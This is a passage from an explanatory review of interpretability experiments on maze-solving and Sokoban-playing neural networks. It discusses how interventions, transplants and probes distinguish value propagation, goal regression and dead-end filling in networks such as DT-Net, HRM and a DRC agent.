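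Square 3 recovers in the first update because square 2 still has the right value. In that same update, square 4 gets 0.9 × 0.59 = 0.53 instead of 0.66, because its best neighbour is square 5, which is farther from the goal. One update later, square 4 is right again and square 5 is too low. The dip moves one square per update, always away from the goal, and lowers each value it reaches by 19% until it disappears at the end of the corridor. Squares 1 and 2 never change.

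Now suppose someone sets square 3 to 1 instead, again only once.

| | Goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the edit | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | **1** | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.73 | **0.90** | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Update 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | **0.81** | 0.66 | **0.81** | 0.53 |
| Update 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | **0.73** | 0.59 | **0.73** |
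| Update 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | **0.66** | 0.53 |
| Update 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | **0.59** |
| Update 6 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The false value spreads in both directions and passes back and forth between neighbours, but it shrinks by a tenth with every update, so after *t* updates it is at most 0.9^*t*. The true value at distance *d* is 0.9^*d*. From update *d* onward the false value cannot exceed this, so the edit no longer affects squares at that distance. In the table, square 2 stays correct from update 2, square 4 from update 4 and square 6 from update 6.

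How long an edit's effect lasts depends on the edit's size and duration. If someone sets square 3 to 5 instead of 1, the error can last about 15 updates longer, because the false value must first shrink from 5 to 1. If someone holds square 3 at 1 through every update, it acts as a second goal and the map never returns to normal. An experimenter who reports that an edit had a lasting effect should therefore also report how large the edit was and how many ticks the edit lasted.

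Next, change the rule so that each square keeps the larger of its old value and 0.9 times its best neighbour. After the same brief edit to 1, the corridor settles at

1, 0.90, 0.90, 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73

and stays there. Square 3 never forgets the edit, and an agent on square 5 or 6 would walk to square 3 and stop. Yet this network contains one number per square and no actions at all. An edit that persists is therefore no proof of a stored plan.

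Recovery doesn't prove the opposite either. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, where pieces of path grow from both ends, the squares on either side of an erased step might restore it within a tick or two. It is the whole pattern after the edit that separates the rules:

| Update rule | After lowering one square | After raising one square |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup, goal held fixed | Quick recovery, with a dip that moves away from the goal | Error fades, and is gone at distance *d* after *d* updates |
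| Keep the larger of old and new values | Quick recovery, no dip | Error is permanent and spreads |
| Stored route without repair | The gap remains | The false step remains |
| Stored route that extends from both ends | The gap fills from either side | The false step may grow into a false path |

The moving dip is the most specific sign of a backup. It requires magnitudes, a comparison between neighbours, and an update that can lower a number. But it is only 19% deep in this example and may be hard to find in a noisy trained network. Finding it would probably require aligning the runs by path distance from the edited square and averaging over many edits.

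### Dating the arrival of information

Another kind of experiment identifies the update at which a piece of the map begins to matter. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, used it on small language models that they had trained from scratch to search graphs. Each problem lists connections in the form "A is B", names a starting node, and asks which of two candidate nodes is reachable from it. Their main model, Bottleneck-latent, reads the problem and then produces six hidden vectors in a row, taking each one as input for the next. It has to answer using only these six vectors.

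The experiment has four steps:

1. Take a problem whose answer is eight connections from the start. Make a twin by swapping the endpoints of two connections at depth *d*, one on the path to the correct candidate and one on a matching path to the wrong candidate. The twin has the same nodes, the same sentence order and the same number of connections at each node, but the opposite answer.
2. Run the model on both problems and save the hidden vectors.
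3. Run the original again, but replace its vector at step *t* with the twin's. Let the model compute the remaining steps itself.
4. Check whether the answer switches to the twin's.

If a search spreads outward from the start, a swap at depth 6 can't affect the hidden vectors until the search reaches that depth. Before then, the two problems should produce nearly the same vectors, so transplanting them from one problem to the other should have no effect. A swap close to the start should matter from an early step. On a plot of depth against step, the transplants that have an effect should fill a triangle.

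Bottleneck-latent showed this triangle. In a separate set of problems with swaps at depth 4, the transplant increased the share of switched answers by up to 69.9 percentage points. The pattern was less clear in a second model that could look back at the problem while answering, and it was absent in a control that received fixed inputs instead of its own hidden vectors. The result is stronger evidence than a picture of a frontier because the transplants changed answers and the control lacked the pattern.

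The triangle was not perfectly regular. Six steps were enough for many problems with up to 12 connections between start and answer, so one step must often cover more than one connection. Accuracy also held up when Cheng and Zhang gave the model five or seven steps instead of six. They call the search "soft" for this reason. Their conclusions come from four-layer models on artificial graphs. Bottleneck-latent is also designed to force everything through the hidden vectors, which may be why those vectors mattered here, whereas Aswal and colleagues could delete Coconut's with almost no effect on a similar task.

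The search in Bottleneck-latent runs forward from the starting node. Cheng and Zhang also checked for backward tracing from the candidates and found no consistent match, so the search is not an example of goal-anchored spread. However, the design could easily be adapted to test for such spread. In a maze, one could swap the destinations of two corridors at *d* moves from the goal. If activity spreads from the goal by one square per update, a transplant should begin to have an effect at about update *d*, and swaps near the goal should have an effect first. The order would be reversed if activity spread from the agent.

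Such a triangle cannot by itself distinguish value propagation from goal regression, since both spread in the same order, but the network's behavior after the transplant might. Suppose the network receives the twin's hidden state while its input still shows the original walls. An ordinary backup will correct the twin's values as it would any wrong starting values, so the original route should return after enough further updates. A stored plan that is never checked would keep the twin's route. The experimenter would have to vary the number of updates after the transplant as well as before it.

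Transplants can also show when information stops affecting the answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports an experiment on short sequences in which the model has to compute an intermediate state before the answer. Replacing the hidden state with one from a run with a different intermediate state changed the answer to that run's answer in 90.1% of cases at the first position, 71.5% two positions later, and 0.5% or less near the end. By then, the intermediate state no longer reached the answer through those positions. A late transplant can therefore have no effect even if the information arrived early and was already used.

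Some networks compute too much per step for this method. Rodrigues and Kang found that their maze solver had largely settled on its path after the first of its 16 steps, each of which contains several smaller updates. Any order among the squares would be visible only within that first step. The network's transformer layers can also connect any two squares directly, so its activity need not spread from neighbour to neighbour.

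### Where the tests can mislead

A large edit can push a network into a state it never reached in training, and its response may then have little to do with its normal computation. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to avoid this when they tested whether path channels store the plan between moves. Instead of holding a channel at zero, they erased only its memory from the previous move and let the network recompute the channel from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. The drop was 41.3 points for 37 randomly chosen path channels and 10.5 points for the 37 other channels. Transplanting states from real runs has a similar advantage, although a state from one maze combined with the walls of another is still unusual.

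The corridor calculation assumes one number per square, but in Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square until only the strongest remains active. If someone briefly lowers "down" on a square where "right" is almost as strong, "right" may take over and keep "down" at zero long after the edit ends. This would look like a lasting change to a stored plan, but the cause would be competition between two nearly equal numbers. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. Removing these weights before editing a single square would make the edit's effects easier to interpret.

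The effect of an edit usually weakens with distance, but this is poor evidence for discounting. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to one square's activations in two maze solvers and measured how much the activations on other squares changed. In one channel of influence in one solver, 58% of the total change fell on squares within one step along the path, compared with 2.6% for randomly chosen squares. Any network that works mainly with local information would show something similar, whether it stores values, moves or neither.

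An evenly spread effect can be just as misleading. If the noise is too weak to matter even on the square where it was added, its tiny effects elsewhere may look uniform, as if the square influenced the whole board. Miyanishi and Morimura therefore adjusted the noise until it lowered the network's prediction on the edited square by roughly 30%, and flagged cases where the drop was below 10%. In the corridor test, it would also help to confirm that the edit had an effect on square 3 before looking for a dip on square 4.

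The choice of score also matters, because a path with one missing square is almost entirely correct but useless to an agent. When Rodrigues and Kang disabled one of their network's two hidden states throughout a run, the accuracy on single squares barely changed, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points.

A trained network may be a hybrid that matches one column of the table in some rows and another column in others. Taufeeque and colleagues compare their path channels to an action-value field, because each square has a number per direction and the network picks the direction with the larger number. But the numbers don't fall as the route gets longer, even though the agent received a penalty of 0.1 for every move in training. The network tends to prefer short routes because their pieces grow at the same speed as those of long routes, so they connect first. Increasing the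 move penalty for the trained network should therefore change nothing, as with regression, while strengthening one direction on a contested square should change the route, as with values. Delaying the growth of the shorter route should make the agent take the longer one, which none of the three columns predicts.

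## What spreads through recurrent networks trained to solve mazes?

The mouse network runs once per move, while a recurrent maze solver applies the same layers repeatedly to an image of a maze, which gives activity time to spread. The solver also has a different task, which is to take a colour image with the start in green and the goal in red and draw the whole path between them in white on a black background.

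*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2026) tested two networks of this kind. DT-Net, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2022, is a recurrent convolutional network that receives the maze again at every update, so it always has the positions of the walls. In training, it runs for a random number of updates and then has to produce the solution after another random number of updates. This trains it to improve its answer from whatever state it has reached. It can run for more updates on larger mazes. PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues published in the same year, computes its answer from a state that further updates don't change.

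Both networks had trained only on 9×9 mazes without loops. Such a maze has exactly one route between any two squares.

### Marks from both ends and from the dead ends

An informal experiment from 2023 ran a network of DT-Net's design, trained on 9×9 mazes, on a 33×33 maze. Plots of its output over 40 updates suggested this procedure:

1. Mark the start and the goal positive, and mark the dead ends negative.
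2. At each update, extend the marks into the neighbouring squares.
3. At a junction, wait until all branches but one have a mark. If any of these marks is positive, the junction turns positive. Otherwise it turns negative.

Here is a small maze with start S and goal G:

```
S  a  b  c  d  G
#  #  e  #  #  #
#  f  g  h  #  #
```

| Update | New positive marks | New negative marks | Still undecided |
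|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S, G | f, h | a, b, c, d, e, g |
| 1 | a, d | g | b, c, e |
| 2 | c | e | b |
| 3 | b | – | – |

After the first update, b's neighbour a is positive, but b stays undecided because c and e are still undecided. At the end, the six squares in the top row are positive and the four below them are negative, which is correct.

These marks are not distances to the goal. Squares a and e are both four moves from the goal, yet a ends up positive and e negative. The timing doesn't give distances either, since a is marked in the first update and b in the last, although b is closer to the goal. The marks aren't subgoals either, because a positive mark on c doesn't specify a condition to achieve or an action that leads on from c. If the start and the goal swapped places, every mark would appear on the same square in the same update.

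The negative marks implement dead-end filling. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, a path that enters a dead end has to turn back, so a dead end can't be on the route unless it is the start or the goal. Erasing a dead end can turn its neighbour into a new one. The positive marks settle some squares sooner, which helps a network that may have to answer after only a few updates.

These three steps must be an incomplete description, however. If the branch below b were much longer, the positive marks from a and c would reach b while e was still undecided, and nothing in the steps would stop a positive mark from spreading down the branch. DT-Net solves large mazes full of such branches, so it must have some way to stop a positive mark once two have met.

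### Why the test mazes need loops

In a maze without loops, value iteration, goal regression and dead-end filling all give the same answer, because there is only one answer to give. A loop can separate them:

```
S  a  b  c  G
#  d  #  e  #
#  f  g  h  #
```

Getting from a to c takes two moves through b or six through the lower squares. Value iteration gives b a distance of 2 from the goal and d a distance of 4, so the route from a goes through b. Exhaustive regression also first reaches the start through b, so both methods give a route of five squares. Dead-end filling leaves all ten squares white, because every square apart from the start and the goal has at least two open neighbours.

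The two sides of the loop need to have different lengths. If they were equally long, both would lie on shortest routes, and a network that used a distance field to mark every square on a shortest route would keep the whole loop, just as dead-end filling does. Even a loop with unequal sides doesn't distinguish value iteration from goal regression, since both methods find the shorter side.

Comparing how many updates a network needs on two types of maze without loops could distinguish dead-end filling from the other two methods. In a winding corridor of 100 squares with no branches, dead-end filling has nothing to erase, but value that moves one square per update takes 99 updates to get from one end to the other. In a maze with a short route and long side branches, dead-end filling takes longer.

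### How closely DT-Net matches dead-end filling

Knutson and colleagues first made the mazes larger without adding loops, using 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. DT-Net solved all of them when run for 3,000 updates. PI-Net did well up to 59×59 but worse on larger mazes, and running it for more than 1,000 updates didn't help. DT-Net's result is evidence against it having memorized familiar layouts, but any of the three methods would produce that result.

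Knutson and colleagues then added loops to the mazes. DT-Net's accuracy dropped steeply even when loops were rare, and running it for more than 30 updates made no difference. Its answers still contained the loops. To check whether DT-Net was using dead-end filling, they implemented that algorithm and ran it on 143,000 mazes with different sizes and numbers of loops. DT-Net's output matched the algorithm's on 98.8% of them, including mazes where both were wrong.

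Most of the evidence comes from the mazes with loops, because on the others any correct solver would give the same output as dead-end filling. A network that picked its route from a correct distance field would have left out the longer side of each loop. It could have made mistakes for other reasons, but they would be unlikely to match those of dead-end filling so often. The match is therefore strong evidence that DT-Net's output does not come from shortest distances, and equally strong evidence against a regression planner that returns a single route.

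Two programs can produce the same picture through different steps. Knutson and colleagues claim only that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling in its output, though they cite earlier work with some evidence that the intermediate steps match too. PI-Net's pictures rarely matched those from dead-end filling exactly. They usually looked similar but had gaps in the white segments, so PI-Net may have learned a less accurate version of the same method.

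### A start with several neighbours

In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. With such starts, both networks had an accuracy of 100% on 9×9 mazes. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more neighbours in their 2024 preprint, DT-Net's accuracy dropped to 72% and PI-Net's to 94%. These figures understate the effect of extra neighbours, because some of the mazes still had a start with only one. Accuracy was perfect with one neighbour and fell with each additional one, up to the maximum of four.

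Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes, because it works no matter how many corridors leave the start. Value iteration and goal regression would have solved them too. The result is therefore evidence that DT-Net had not fully learned any of the three.

The procedure with positive and negative marks suggests a possible cause of the failures. If the start has a single neighbour, that neighbour must be on the route, so a positive mark can move there without error. If the start has three neighbours, only one is on the route, but positive marks might enter all three corridors before the negative marks arrive from the far ends. This would also explain why the share of failures stayed about the same as the mazes grew, since the errors would begin beside the start. But this explanation predicts extra white squares, and some of the wrong answers instead lacked large parts of the correct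 path. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures.

They answer "Partially" to the question of whether these networks have learned an algorithm. They think DT-Net approximately learned dead-end filling, but they found no clear evidence of an algorithm in the many other networks they trained.

### Training on mazes with loops

If no training maze has a loop, filling dead ends and finding shortest paths fit the training data equally well. Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net may have learned the simplest algorithm that fits. They relate this to goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere.

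To see whether different training data would help, they trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with varying numbers of loops. The networks were DT-Net, IT-Net (a simpler relative of PI-Net) and, for comparison, an ordinary 30-layer convolutional network. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how common the loops were. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 sharply increased overall test accuracy, especially for DT-Net.

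Knutson and colleagues take this jump as a possible sign that DT-Net switched to a different kind of algorithm, one that can handle loops, as both value iteration and goal regression can. But the networks trained on loops became worse at solving larger mazes, whereas a correct local update should work on mazes of any size if it is repeated enough times. Their errors were also less consistent, which made it harder to identify any algorithm. In one looped maze, IT-Net marked a valid route that was longer than necessary, whereas a readout from a correct distance field would give a shortest route.

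DT-Net and IT-Net differ in architecture and training method, yet they generalized about equally well. So what a network of this type computes may depend more on its training mazes than on its architecture. One can't infer the algorithm from the fact that the network is recurrent and convolutional.

### Hidden states that never settle

Knutson and colleagues tested whether a solver's hidden state settles once it has found the route. One might expect it to, because value iteration converges, the sets in exhaustive regression stop growing, and dead-end filling eventually has no dead ends left to fill. They let both networks run for 3,000 updates and then followed their hidden states for another 400.

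PI-Net always reached a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. DT-Net usually ended in a two-point cycle, alternating between two states. It did this in 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and in all 100 at 39×39. In a few larger mazes, it instead alternated between two separate loops of points, which Knutson and colleagues call a two-loop cycle.

These cycles had no apparent effect on accuracy. DT-Net gave perfect answers while its state kept changing, whereas PI-Net made errors on large mazes even though its state had settled. DT-Net's hidden state as a whole therefore isn't a finished value map, but part of it could still be one, since the changes don't affect the painted route.

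The cycles complicate interventions. If someone edits DT-Net's state and compares it with an unedited run one update ahead, the two states could differ greatly just because they are at opposite points of the cycle. Comparing states after the same number of updates avoids this, although an edit might shift the timing of the cycle.

### Benchmarks with only one route

Newer maze benchmarks have the same weakness as DT-Net's training data. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) introduced Maze-Unique, a set of 30×30 mazes without loops, so that each maze has a single correct answer. This simplifies scoring, but it also means dead-end filling can solve every maze in the set.

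Hoover and colleagues demonstrated this with their basic model, which has only 18 learned parameters and solved all 1,000 test mazes after 0.13 seconds of training. It starts with every open square switched on, then repeatedly picks a random square from those that have become dead ends and switches it off. No wave spreads from the goal, and the squares switch off in a partly random order. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), the 27-million-parameter network that Rodrigues and Kang studied, averaged only 40% on the same mazes over three training runs, with very uneven results. So a high score on Maze-Unique is no evidence that a network computes values or plans, and a low score may reflect the network's training more than the difficulty of the mazes.

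In Maze-Hard, an older set of 30×30 mazes, a single maze can have between 10,000 and 10 billion equally short routes, according to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026). Dead-end filling alone can't choose among them. A network also needs some information about length to exclude longer routes, though not necessarily a complete distance field.

### How far influence travels in recursive reasoning models

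HRM updates two hidden states, usually called the high-level and low-level states, at different speeds. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). The versions of both models analyzed on mazes use attention, which connects squares directly, so they don't need a travelling wave.

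HRM and TRM are the two maze solvers in Miyanishi and Morimura's noise experiment. The 58% reported earlier came from TRM's high-level state on Maze-Hard mazes. Other channels gave very different results, some of them close to the random baseline of 2.6%:

| Where they added and measured the noise | Share of change within one step |
|---|---|
| HRM, high-level state, same cycle | 37.3% |
| TRM, high-level state, same cycle | 58.0% |
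| TRM, low-level state, same cycle | 3.2% |
| TRM, high-level state, one cycle to another | 3.9% |

Within a cycle, much of the influence in the high-level state stays close to the edited square. By a later cycle in TRM, it is spread almost evenly over the route. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that repeated updates build local changes into a solution for the whole maze. But these percentages include the change on the edited square, so even 58% doesn't mean that most of the influence moves to a neighbouring square.

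The measurement also combines changes in both directions along the route. In a settled distance field, a small disturbance should mainly affect squares farther from the goal, as the dip in the corridor did. Adding up the changes on the goal side and the start side separately could test for this. Much larger changes on the start side would support a simple distance field, while equal changes would count against one.

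Miyanishi and Morimura found that TRM, like HRM, forms much of the route in its first step. Rodrigues and Kang showed that HRM's later states still matter. When they replaced HRM's low-level state with one from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onward. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final readout, when it lowered the share by 26 points. The low-level state therefore carries information about the particular maze, but this experiment doesn't show whether that information is distances, planned moves or just the painted route.

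### From the goal, from the start or everywhere at once?

*TACIT* (2026) examines the order in which parts of a route appear when a diffusion transformer solves a maze. The network turns an image of the unsolved maze into an image of the solution over a series of small steps. The researchers divided each route into a start, a middle and an end, and recorded when the pixels in each part first appeared. In each of the 20 mazes, all three parts appeared at the same step.

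This is evidence against the network drawing the route one square at a time from either end, but it is weaker evidence about how the network finds the route. The network's attention connects distant parts of the maze within a single step, and a search could spread through its hidden layers before any of the route becomes visible. DT-Net could also seem to draw a route all at once if its output were checked only after many updates.

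*Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) shows a different pattern in a network trained to list the moves through a 39×39 maze. The network runs for 50 internal steps, and its attention follows a path through the maze while it predicts the moves. This looks more like tracing a route than spreading values over a board. But the attention maps alone can't show whether the network finds the route as it traces it or has already found it. The network solved 61.6% of the test mazes on average, with large differences between training runs.

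Swapping the start and the goal is another way to test whether a network treats the two ends differently. The shortest routes stay the same, so a method that treats both ends alike should give the same answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that using swapped mazes as extra versions of each puzzle improved HRM's accuracy. The swapped version could not have helped if HRM always gave the same route for both, so HRM treats the two ends differently at least some of the time. This might be because its computation starts from one end, or because it learned somewhat different responses to the two symbols.

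Neural cellular automata are closer to DT-Net, because every cell of the grid updates itself from the cells around it by the same learned rule. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a version in which each cell reads only from its 3×3 surroundings almost never completed a path through a 30×30 maze. A version that reads from farther away found a shortest path in 64.3% of mazes, and one that learns where to read from did so in 95.2%. Local updates are enough to solve mazes, since the wavefront method finds shortest paths using only local updates, so the first version probably failed because it had too few updates or because training didn't find a suitable rule. Training may find a rule more easily when the network can read from farther away, but the network's activity then doesn't have to pass through every square between the goal and the start.

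## What spreads back from the targets in Sokoban-playing networks?

A network that plays Sokoban has to act on its route, while DT-Net only has to draw one through a maze. Some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent. If the agent pushes a box into a corner with no target, the box is stuck and the level is lost. Researchers have also worked out parts of the Sokoban networks' method from the weights, which is further than they have gone with maze solvers.

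The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose connections are convolutions, so every square of the board has its own stored numbers. The usual version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. On each run, or tick, the first layer receives the last layer's output from the previous tick. All layers also receive the current board, along with averages and maxima over the whole board from the previous tick. These averages and maxima let some information cross the board without travelling from square to square.

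A DRC gets no explicit training in planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one by trial and error on levels with four boxes in an 8×8 area. The network lost 0.1 points per move, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Future rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.97 per step. After two billion moves, the network solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. When it had to wait six steps before its first move, it solved 81.3% of the medium levels. A larger network without recurrence solved only 59.4% of them.

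### The plan that probes decode

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and probed it for the direction in which a box will next leave a square and the side from which the agent will next step onto that square. One-square probes did nearly as well as 3×3 probes, so the network stores information about each square's directions at the square itself.

The decoded directions usually form connected routes when drawn as arrows on the board. The agent's arrows lead to boxes, and the boxes' arrows lead to targets. The plans often have small flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route.

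To see how the plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied their probes after each of the 15 extra ticks. The F1 score rose over these ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded routes also became longer.

They also noticed that the agent often walks in a loop without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level, even though this loses points and training would be expected to remove it. During these loops, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at the same point in other episodes. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. Most of the loops therefore seem to give the network more ticks before a move it can't undo. This is good evidence that the network computes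 something useful while the agent waits, but it doesn't distinguish value iteration from goal regression, because both would benefit from the extra ticks.

The order in which squares join the plan is more informative. In some levels that Bush and colleagues examined, a route grew forward from a box. In others it grew backward from a target, and often several pieces grew at once. They compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal until the two searches meet. Their main text and a figure caption differ on which of two example levels shows the backward growth, so the later analysis of the weights is better evidence for backward growth. In other levels, the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one, or it switched a box to a different target. These observations come from individual levels and don't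 show how common each pattern is.

Bush and colleagues also followed the plans through training by saving a copy of the network every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies with better probe scores generally solved more additional levels when the agent waited before moving. This fits the idea that the agent uses the plans, but training could also have improved both abilities separately.

### Changing the plan

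In a stronger test, Bush and colleagues wrote new plans into the activations. They built 25 levels in which the agent could take a short or long route to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. Rotations and reflections turned these into 200 levels of each kind. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for a direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

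| Layer edited | Agent takes the long way | Random vectors | Box takes the long route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did much worse on average than the trained ones, though their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. For boxes, edits worked better in later layers, possibly because these layers are closer to the readout and leave less computation in which the original route could return.

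In these experiments, the "never" edits lasted the whole level, and the direction edit lasted until the agent or the box had made the chosen move. Such edits can redirect both a network that uses values and one that follows a plan. The network's behavior after an edit stops is more useful evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could fix the network on one of two equally good plans. But when they imposed a worse plan, the network usually formed a better one after they stopped, and the agent followed it.

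This looks like the corridor in which a false value fades, and it rules out a stored route that nothing checks. But Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square the box or agent was on, and they suggest that the activations on other squares still contained the old plan. If so, a route that grows from both ends could have repaired the edited square without any values.

Their edits often failed on hard levels, where an edit to a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases on average. The edits seemed to work only if they did not leave the box obviously stuck, for example against a wall that it would later have to leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box. So the direction that a probe decodes on one square does not determine the move by itself, and something else in the network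 can override a bad push.

### Channels that hold the route

In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels in the network's three layers. They sorted the channels into groups, then edited some of the groups to check whether they could change the agent's action.

| Group | Number of channels | Edits that changed the action as intended |
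|---|---|---|
| Future box moves in one direction | 20 | 86.3% |
| Future agent moves in one direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Moves in several directions combined | 29 | – |
| Next action, marked at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Next action, copied across the board | 4 | 99.7% |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 | – |
| No clear meaning | 21 | – |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6% of its original value, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network therefore carries most of its plan in the path channels. The score for agent moves is low partly because the test included moves when the agent was pushing a box, and the box channels determine those moves.

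To turn a box route into an action, the network first copies the route into the agent channels with a shift. For example, the agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so one of the "agent down" channels copies a "box down" channel one square higher. The agent channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. Other channels then pick out the move on the agent's square. The network spreads the strongest signal across the whole board, and the final layers use it to choose the action.

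This readout uses directions already present on the squares. It doesn't compare the agent's neighbouring squares to see which is closest to a target, so it couldn't use a single distance field, but it could still use an action-value field.

Short-term path channels predict roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones predict moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If the first box is due to go right and the second down, "right" is active in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. The active "right" suppresses the short-term "down". After the first box has moved, the suppression ends and "down" passes into the short-term channel.

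An ordinary action-value field has one number for "right" and one for "down" on that square, which can't represent that one box should go right first and another should go down later. Adding channels for later moves solves this, much as adding a second map did for the agent without a key. This supports calling the activations a plan, since they record some of the order in which the moves should happen.

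### How a route grows from both ends

The kernels that process the board start the routes. In the "box right" channels, they activate squares to the right of a box, because the box would pass through those squares if it kept moving right. They also activate squares to the left of a target, because a box there would reach the target by moving right. The other directions work the same way.

Other kernels then extend these segments. One set carries "right" to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from the box. Another carries "right" to the next square on the left, which extends a route backward from the target. A third set handles turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's.

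In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a row and the target is on square 8, so the box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 7. Each segment starts with one square and grows by one square per update.

| Update | "Right" marks that grow from the box | "Right" marks that grow from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

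The segments meet on square 4 after three updates. If activity spread only from the target at the same speed, it would need six updates to reach the box. The middle of the route is also the last part to become active, whereas in a distance field that spreads from the target, the box's square gets its value last. The real network starts with longer segments and works in several layers at once, so its timing is less regular. On a 20×20 level, the routes reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

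The weights for straight growth are larger than those for turns, so a route usually continues straight until something blocks it. Walls, targets and the squares next to boxes send the path channels negative signals that stop the route from growing there. Taufeeque and colleagues call the extension kernels a transition model because they encode where a push takes a box and which square the box must have come from.

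The half of this process that starts at the target resembles goal regression. Regressing "box on 8" through a push to the right gives three conditions: box on 7, agent on 6, and square 8 clear. The network has a rough counterpart for each. It marks "right" on square 7, its agent channels shift that mark to the square behind the box, and its stopping signals keep routes out of walls. Matching these to the three conditions is an interpretation of the weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't present the channels as lists of preconditions.

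Goal regression considers all the conditions for a push together. If the agent can't stand behind the box, the planner immediately drops the push as impossible. The network represents the box's route in one set of channels and the agent's position in another, and the copying that Taufeeque and colleagues describe goes from the box's channels to the agent's. It isn't clear how strongly an impossible position for the agent affects the box's route.

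A bent corridor one square wide would test whether a network accounts for the agent's position when it plans a box's route. A box can't go around the corner, because the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it in the new direction. A planner that regresses the full conditions would never route a box around that corner, but a rule that only extends the box's path would. If the network briefly represented the route and then removed it, this would suggest that it extends paths first and checks the agent's position later. The test would work just as well on a value map, which would contain the same error if it were computed as though the box could move by itself.

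### How a blocked branch disappears

Growth in a straight line can lead a route into a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues followed an example on a 20×20 level, where a route grew backward from the target:

1. At a junction, the route could continue straight or turn. It continued straight, because the weights for straight growth are larger.
2. It reached a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.
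3. The activation at the second wall became strongly negative.
4. The negative activation spread back along the branch and weakened the straight direction at the junction.
5. The other direction took over at the junction, and the new branch joined the route that was growing from the box.

To check that the negative activation caused the change, they made it positive at the second wall. The network then kept the bad branch and continued the route through the wall. They repeated this test across 512 levels, at moments when a square in the plan had lost more than half its activation in one step just after a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They say the short-term rate is lower because negative activations in those channels also help to choose between directions and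 to avoid pushes that trap a box.

Taufeeque and colleagues see this as part of a valuation mechanism, because information about a bad outcome travels along a path and changes a choice elsewhere. The result of the intervention alone is consistent with many methods. For example, changing a wall's penalty into a reward in a value iteration network would also create routes through the wall.

The direction in which the negative signal travels is stronger evidence, and it counts against a plain value map. In a distance field around the target, a square's number depends on the squares between it and the target, so a wall farther out can't change it. In the network, the negative signal starts at the far end of the branch and travels toward the target, reducing the activation on squares from which a box might well reach the target. Action values should not fall on these squares, because pushing a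 box toward the target from them is still a good action. The activation seems to depend on whether the square belongs to a route that can still connect to the box.

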